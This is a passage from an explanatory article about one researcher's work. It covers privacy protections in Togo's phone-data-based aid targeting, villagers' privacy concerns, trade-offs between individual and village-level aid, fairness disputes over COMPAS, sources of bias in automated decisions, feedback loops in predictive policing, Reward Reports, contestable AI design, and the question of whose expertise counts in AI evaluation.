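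How much this improves privacy depends on the attack. Protection against singling out one person's record rose by 8,480 percent from a score near zero, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 13 percent of the score for ordinary differential privacy. Protection against guessing a person's attributes improved about as much. But against an attacker who tries to tell likely values of a record from unlikely ones, the score was only 0.07, compared with 0.84 for ordinary differential privacy. That weakness is hard to avoid because the program itself has to distinguish poor people from rich ones. The total epsilon was also fairly high, between 2.5 and 4.

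The results were similar for a Nigerian lender that uses phone data to decide who gets loans of about $10. With B at 0.1, the lender lost 12 percent of its profit and its customers gained strong protection against the first two attacks. An agency that mainly fears leaked or stolen records could reasonably accept this trade-off, but it does much less for people who don't want the agency itself to know that they are poor.

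### What villagers worried about

Few people had asked Novissi's intended recipients what they wanted to hide, or from whom. In their 2023 research agenda on privacy in digital finance, Blumenstock and Kohli warned that protections designed without this knowledge might not address people's concerns. They noted, for example, that some African communities object to outsiders receiving even aggregate statistics about them.

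Kahn and colleagues interviewed 124 people in rural Togo between 2021 and 2023, 32 of them specifically about privacy. In early interviews, some people assumed that phone companies recorded the content of calls, and many couldn't imagine how anyone would use the data. Kahn and Kohli (2024) recall in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* that questions about the data often met with blank stares. The team then made picture cards showing what phones record, and asked people how they would feel if a spouse, neighbors or the government knew that information.

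When asked what they would keep private, the 32 participants most often mentioned money. Fourteen spoke of the shame of being poor, and nine spoke of other people's jealousy if they did well. Several feared this jealousy would lead to witchcraft. Six wanted to keep control of their money. One woman had told only her brother-in-law that her family had gone three days without food. Another hid her profits because her husband would take them to go drinking.

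The team discussed phone metadata with 15 participants, and 11 of them worried mainly about people nearby. A man who was having an affair didn't want his wife to see his mobile money transfers, though he was less worried about his call records. He didn't mind the government seeing the transfers, because "they can't envy me." Many villagers felt safer because the government was far away, whereas experts usually worry that distant institutions will gain power through data. Some villagers also hoped the government would send help if it knew they were poor. Only one man described the phone as a surveillance tool.

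Villagers' approval depended on how the government would use their phone data. The researchers read four scenarios to 13 participants, and all 13 rejected using the data to force poor people to work or to punish people who didn't practice a religion. They approved of using it to direct aid, but ten raised doubts about accuracy. One woman pointed out that the money in a person's account may belong to somebody else.

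The sample is small, and the setting may have made the government look better. Many participants at first took the researchers for Novissi staff, local officials helped recruit them, and many interviews took place in public. In their 2025 journal article, Kahn and colleagues argue that a good design has to address the experts' fears as well as the participants'. Handing phone data to a village elder would weaken the state's control but expose people to their neighbors, while leaving it with the government would do the reverse. They suggest strict limits on who may see the data and for how long, and phone menus that don't reveal who receives aid.

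The last suggestion matters because rural families often share a phone. Private mobility matrices and targeted differential privacy can't stop a husband from reading a message about his wife's payment.

### Individuals or whole communities

Receiving aid can itself reveal that somebody is poor. Jacobsen and Kohli cite the Togo interviews on this point. They compare the privacy of two ways to allocate aid: individual-level allocation, which pays the poorest people, and unit-level allocation, which pays everybody in the worst-off groups, such as villages.

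For individual payments they use joint differential privacy, which lets a person's result depend freely on their own data but limits how much those data can affect what everyone else receives. An agency can achieve this by calculating a poverty cutoff with random noise added and privately telling each person whether they fall below it. One person's data barely move the cutoff, so other people's results reveal almost nothing about that person. The guarantee fails if a neighbor sees the payment, though a payment reveals less when the whole village is paid.

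The paper evaluates each strategy by its regret, the difference between the most good the budget could have done and the good it actually does. In the model, each grant raises welfare by the same amount up to a ceiling, so regret can be counted in grants. An agency loses grants when it spends money on surveys or pays people already near the ceiling, whom the paper calls high-welfare.

Suppose a country of 10 million people can afford 2 million grants, and half its people are high-welfare. The Gini coefficient for inequality between villages, which is zero when all villages are alike, is 0.2. If surveying one person costs a tenth of a grant, the individual strategy surveys 6.7 million people and loses about 667,000 grants. The unit strategy needs far fewer surveys but gives some grants to high-welfare villagers, and loses at most about 800,000. If a survey costs a fifth of a grant, the individual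 strategy loses 1 million grants and the unit strategy is better.

More generally, individual targeting has the advantage when the cost of a survey, as a fraction of a grant, is below

(k/P) × r / (1 − r), where r = ρ(1 − G),

as long as it is also below 1 − k/P. Here k is the number of grants, P the population, ρ the high-welfare share and G the Gini coefficient. In the example the limit is about 0.13. Small budgets, expensive surveys, low average welfare and high inequality between villages all favor the unit strategy.

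This paper uses ψ in place of epsilon. A guarantee with epsilon 1 implies a ψ of 0.5, and one with epsilon 0.1 implies a ψ of 0.005. The formula does not include ψ. The number of grants lost to privacy grows so slowly with population that it hardly affects which strategy is better in a large program. The table gives the main terms of the bound for the individual strategy, at 95 percent confidence and before any survey costs.

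| Population | Grants available | Lost to privacy at ψ = 0.5 | Lost to privacy at ψ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 54 | 537 |
| 10 million | 2 million | 115 | 1,153 |

Even under the stronger guarantee, a national program would lose only a small share of its grants, but a town with 2,000 grants could lose more than a quarter of them. The paper's conclusion therefore shouldn't be applied to small programs without checking how many grants they would lose.

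Jacobsen and Kohli also consider an agency that, as in Togo, has data on everybody and uses surveys only to train a predictive model. They find that the unit strategy is better when

(k/P) × (1 − G) × ρ / σ ≤ 1/2,

assuming that the best possible predictor is among the models the agency can train. Here σ measures how unpredictable welfare remains even with that predictor. Averaging over a village cancels out much of this uncertainty, so the unit strategy suffers less from it.

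This second condition is weaker evidence than the first because it compares upper bounds on regret, and the bound for individuals can be very loose. With σ at 0.3 and grants for 20 percent of the population, that bound allows a loss of grants equal to 30 percent of the population, which is more than the program has. The strategy favored by the condition therefore has the better guarantee but may still do worse in practice.

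The results from Togo fit the point about inequality. Aiken and colleagues found that targeting aid with phone data outperformed targeting by area by a wider margin in the 100 poorest cantons than in a simulated nationwide program. Where people live is a weaker predictor of their poverty when all the areas are poor.

The model leaves out much that a real agency would care about. It adds up everyone's welfare, so a country where half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0 counts as equal to one where everybody has 0.5. It assumes aid helps every recipient by the same amount until they reach the ceiling, although a grant may do far more for a family without food. It also doesn't account for people who change their behavior to qualify, such as a trader who makes fewer calls to look poor.

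## Fairness, feedback and expertise in governing automated decisions

An aid program can protect everyone's data and still treat people unfairly. Kohli did most of his work on fairness before he turned to aid, in papers and tutorials from 2018 to 2020 with Berkeley colleagues in law, computer science and other fields.

### What fairness means to different disciplines

In February 2018, Kohli, Renata Barreto and Kroll gave a tutorial called "A Shared Lexicon for Research and Practice in Human-Centered Software Systems." It was part of a series for social scientists at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

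*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019), by Mulligan, Kroll, Kohli and Richmond Wong, examines how the word "fairness" causes confusion between disciplines. American lawyers, for example, distinguish two kinds of discrimination. A lender who rejects applicants because of their race commits disparate treatment. A lender who never looks at race but relies on ZIP codes may still cause disparate impact, because some ethnic groups are concentrated in particular areas. Lawyers also care about due process, which includes a person's chance to see and answer the evidence. Many social scientists object to treating race as a variable that an analyst can delete, since racism also shapes the rest of the data.

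Computer scientists need a definition of fairness they can calculate, and each of their formulas captures only part of what other people mean by the word. Demographic parity, for instance, requires the same acceptance rate for every group. A system that accepts 80 percent of men on their merits and 80 percent of women by lottery satisfies it. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, but somebody has to decide which people are similar.

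The paper's main case is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among people not re-arrested within two years, the tool had rated black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Although the two sides agreed about how the tool performed, they disagreed about what fairness required.

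They were also asking for things that conflict mathematically. Suppose that in both groups, police re-arrest 60 percent of people with a high rating and 20 percent of people with a low one. Also suppose that police re-arrest 50 percent of group A overall and 30 percent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High rating, re-arrested | 450 | 150 |
| High rating, not re-arrested | 300 | 100 |
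| Low rating, re-arrested | 50 | 150 |
| Low rating, not re-arrested | 200 | 600 |
| Share with a high rating among those not re-arrested | 60% | 14% |

The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but the last row shows the kind of gap ProPublica objected to. To close that gap, the designers would have to make the ratings mean different things in the two groups. The conflict would disappear if both groups had the same re-arrest rate, but in Broward County the rates were far apart.

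Mulligan and colleagues think the dispute also focused too narrowly on the scores. They cite the sociologist Angèle Christin's interviews with a senior judge who ignored such scores and probation officers who changed the entries until the score looked right to them. A fair score is weak evidence that the court's decision is fair if the people who receive it ignore it or adjust its inputs. Courts might also achieve some of their aims without a score, for example by reminding people of their court dates.

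The authors offer a "Fairness Analytic" to bring such disagreements into the open. It has six dimensions, which prompt a group to ask:

- what fairness is for, and why this decision should be fair (theory)
- whose viewpoint counts, and whether "the system" means the software alone or the whole court (relationship to society)
- who could act unfairly, how, and with what consequences (unfairness)
- whom fairness should protect, what it should give them and by what means (protection and provision)
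- which domain, period and measurements the discussion covers (context)

The analytic would probably have made the COMPAS dispute clearer, but it would not have settled it. The authors applied it after the main arguments were already known, which is an easy test. They say it is best used at the start of a project, and one of them hoped to try it on risk-assessment pilots in 16 California counties.

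In *Common Pitfalls for Studying the Human Side of Machine Learning*, Kroll, Kohli and Mulligan (2018) asked the audience at a machine-learning conference to consider a company that rates babysitters from 1 to 5 using their social media posts. Candidates must consent to the rating, but they are asked only after a possible employer requests it, so they could lose the job by refusing. Explaining each score would not remove that pressure. The technology publisher Packt (2018) reported that Kohli told the audience that building a fair system doesn't really matter if its context is fundamentally unfair. That seems too strong, since a less biased score can still help someone in an unfair court.

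### Where bias enters

Kohli wrote *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) with Roel Dobbe and Sarah Dean, both from Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department, and Thomas Gilbert, from its rhetoric department. The paper argues that engineers often miss the bias that designers add and the bias that develops during use, because they look for bias in the data they start with.

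They call the bias that designers add technical bias, and give four sources of it:

- **Measurement bias** comes from how designers record things. When Netflix replaced ratings of one to five stars with likes, a film that a viewer found pleasant and one that they loved could end up with the same rating.
- **Modeling bias** comes from simplification. A model keeps some features of a person and loses others, and the ones it keeps may be poor stand-ins for what matters.
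- **Label bias** comes from the outcome that the model learns to predict. Police have records of arrests, not of all crimes, so a model trained on arrests may learn where police look.
- **Optimization bias** comes from choosing which errors to reduce. A tool that misses fewer dangerous people may send more harmless ones to jail.

Each source of bias involves a judgment about what counts as good evidence or a good result, so more data alone won't remove it. In the COMPAS case, for example, group differences in re-arrest may partly reflect differences in policing. If so, a score that predicts re-arrest equally well for everyone could still be wrong about who commits crimes.

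### Bias that grows through feedback

Emergent bias arises when a system is used, for example through feedback between its decisions and later data. Dobbe and colleagues illustrate it with predictive policing, in which police use records of past crimes to decide where to patrol. Officers find more crime where they patrol, and the crimes they find enter the records that guide the next patrols. Surveillance of a neighborhood can therefore increase regardless of its true crime rate.

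Suppose two neighborhoods have equal crime, but by chance the records show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. A police department sends its only patrol to the neighborhood with more recorded crime, and the patrol records five crimes a week. After ten weeks the records show 61 crimes and 10. If the department instead divided patrol time in proportion to the records, the ratio would on average stay at 11 to 10, so collecting more data would not correct the imbalance.

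A single snapshot of the data can't reveal this problem, because a neighborhood with a lot of crime and one with a lot of police may look the same. Dobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from engineers who model aircraft and power grids in operation. They also warn that societies are harder to model than machines because societies change more slowly and depend on outside factors such as the economy.

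The paper ends with three recommendations for practitioners. They should do "fairness forensics", which means tracking biases openly and discussing them with experts in the relevant field. They should acknowledge that their background and training affect which problems they notice and what evidence they accept. They should also practice value-sensitive design, in which designers work with users and other affected people to decide what values a system should serve.

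This is sensible advice, but none of it directly breaks the policing loop. To do that, a department would need evidence that doesn't depend on where it sent its patrols, such as a survey of crime victims. The paper is a short position paper without experiments, and its authors say they don't offer complete answers.

### Reinforcement learning and Reward Reports

Dobbe and colleagues remark that machine-learning systems in feedback with society may be better described as reinforcement learning systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting. It observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward, then repeats the process. Its goal is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that makes the total reward as large as possible:

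r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one.

An ordinary predictive model has no such goal, but an organization that keeps acting on its predictions and retraining it can produce similar behavior. In the policing example, the department observes its records and acts by sending patrols. If it treats each recorded crime as a success, recorded crimes serve as the reward, and the department can earn more of it without making anyone safer.

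Two of Kohli's co-authors later developed this idea into a proposal for documenting such systems. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed that designers keep a public account of what a system optimizes and why. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) set out a template with six sections, covering basic details, the system's goal, its effects on institutions and people, technical design, evaluation, and plans for maintenance. Designers update the report after deployment and log each change, so readers can compare what the designers expected with what happened. For example, a police department would have to state whether it rewards recorded crimes and what evidence would make it reconsider.

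Kohli does not appear to have worked on this proposal. He is not an author of either paper, the first paper's acknowledgments mention Dobbe but not him, and lists of his publications include nothing on Reward Reports. His documented link to the governance of reinforcement learning is the 2018 paper.

That paper is one of his few direct links to AI safety. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, on the unintended harm that badly designed systems can cause. In their work on automated decisions, Kohli and his co-authors discuss harms such as unfair sentences, excessive policing, professional mistakes and loss of privacy. They do not discuss whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so these papers give no evidence of Kohli's views on that question.

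### Letting professionals challenge the system

The Reward Reports template includes a question about whether people can contest a system's decisions. Kohli had already worked on this issue in *Shaping Our Tools*, a 2020 book chapter with Kluttz and Mulligan about contestability, the ability of people who use or are subject to a system to question and challenge its outputs. They argue that doctors, lawyers and other professionals need systems they can challenge while using them.

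Older expert systems followed rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists, so other specialists could check the rules. A predictive model derives its rules from data. These rules may be too complex for anyone to follow, and they can change as the model learns. Transparency is therefore limited, because people may not understand a model even with full access to its code and data.

Explanations can help, but they are hard to get right. The chapter gives the example of a model that uses 500 features to rate a patient's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high. A list of all 500 would be almost useless to the doctor. The few features that made the rating high instead of medium would be more useful, but they may differ from patient to patient. Even then, a doctor who disagrees may have to override the system or appeal to someone else, and neither step updates the model.

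In a contestable system, the professional can trace a prediction to the information behind it, test how it would change under other assumptions, and record a disagreement, which the system can then use to improve. The chapter draws on earlier work by Hirsch and colleagues, who designed a machine-learning tool for assessing and training psychotherapists. They recommended introducing such tools in stages with expert users, letting therapists see what makes up a score, and watching for harmful patterns across many cases. Without these protections, managers could use the scores as a crude measure of a therapist's performance.

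The chapter's main legal example is predictive coding, software that helps lawyers find relevant documents during a lawsuit. The software selects a document if its estimated likelihood of being relevant meets a set threshold. A low threshold finds more relevant documents but also gives lawyers more irrelevant ones to read. Kluttz and colleagues want professionals to set such thresholds for each case and keep them visible, instead of accepting a default.

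Some existing tools offer parts of this. Google's What-If Tool lets users edit data and see how a model's results change. LIME explains a single prediction by building a simple model that imitates the complex one near that case. Both mainly provide information, so designers would still have to add a way for users to respond. American law also gives makers of medical software a reason to support independent judgment. Software that recommends treatments can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can review the basis for its advice and do not have to rely mainly on it.

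*Shaping Our Tools* describes contestable design as "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques". It reports mixed evidence on whether explanations improve decisions and includes no experiment showing that contestable systems do better. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which cites the chapter, nevertheless reported that contestability was gaining support in guidelines for ethical AI.

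The probation officers in Christin's interviews who changed entries to get the score they wanted were already contesting the tool, though unofficially. A contestable system would at least make such changes visible. But legislatures adopted risk scores partly to limit the biases of people in the courts, and a system that learns from those people's corrections could learn their biases. Giving professionals more control also doesn't necessarily help the defendant. The chapter's definition includes people subject to a decision, but most of its examples are about the professionals who use the tool.

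### Whose expertise counts

Kohli returned to this question in his 2024 paper with Zoe Kahn on evaluating the social effects of generative AI. They distinguish domain experts, who have training in a field such as law, history or data science, from experiential experts, whose expertise comes from living the experience in question or being close to someone who does.

They compare an evaluation to the design of an airplane. Structural engineers make the plane strong enough, aerodynamicists make it efficient, and passengers judge whether it is comfortable. Engineers and passengers shouldn't take over each other's roles. The comparison explains well why an evaluation needs several kinds of knowledge, and why no group's knowledge is always the most important. It works less well when several groups have relevant knowledge about the same question. In Togo, for example, villagers and privacy researchers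 both had relevant knowledge about privacy, but they feared different things.

Kahn and Kohli apply the distinction to an existing framework for evaluating generative AI. Nearly 60 domain experts from industry, universities, civil society and government developed it, but experiential experts were not among them. Kahn and Kohli suggest that people in poorer countries might broaden the framework's categories or add new ones, such as effects on relationships within a community.

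The expertise evaluators need also depends on the topic. To judge the environmental impact of an AI system, they might need specialists who can calculate carbon emissions, people who live near data centers, and historians who know how earlier infrastructure changed a place. Besides listing everyone the system affects, evaluators have to ask what each person knows that others don't.

The paper leaves five groups of questions open:

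1. Are there important kinds of expert besides these two?
2. How should evaluators decide which experts they need, how many of each, and what to ask them?
3. How can people without technical training give useful input, and how much technical detail do they need?
4. What counts as a harm, and which harms matter most?
5. What should happen when experts disagree?

The question "Who decides?" appears under both the second and the fourth. An evaluator could consult many residents but still let engineers define harm, and then the residents' knowledge might have little effect. To handle disagreements, Kahn and Kohli suggest deferring to one kind of expert on some topics and combining the experts' views on others. They give no rule for deciding which topics are which, so the organization running the evaluation will probably make that choice itself, much as organizations already do with epsilon.
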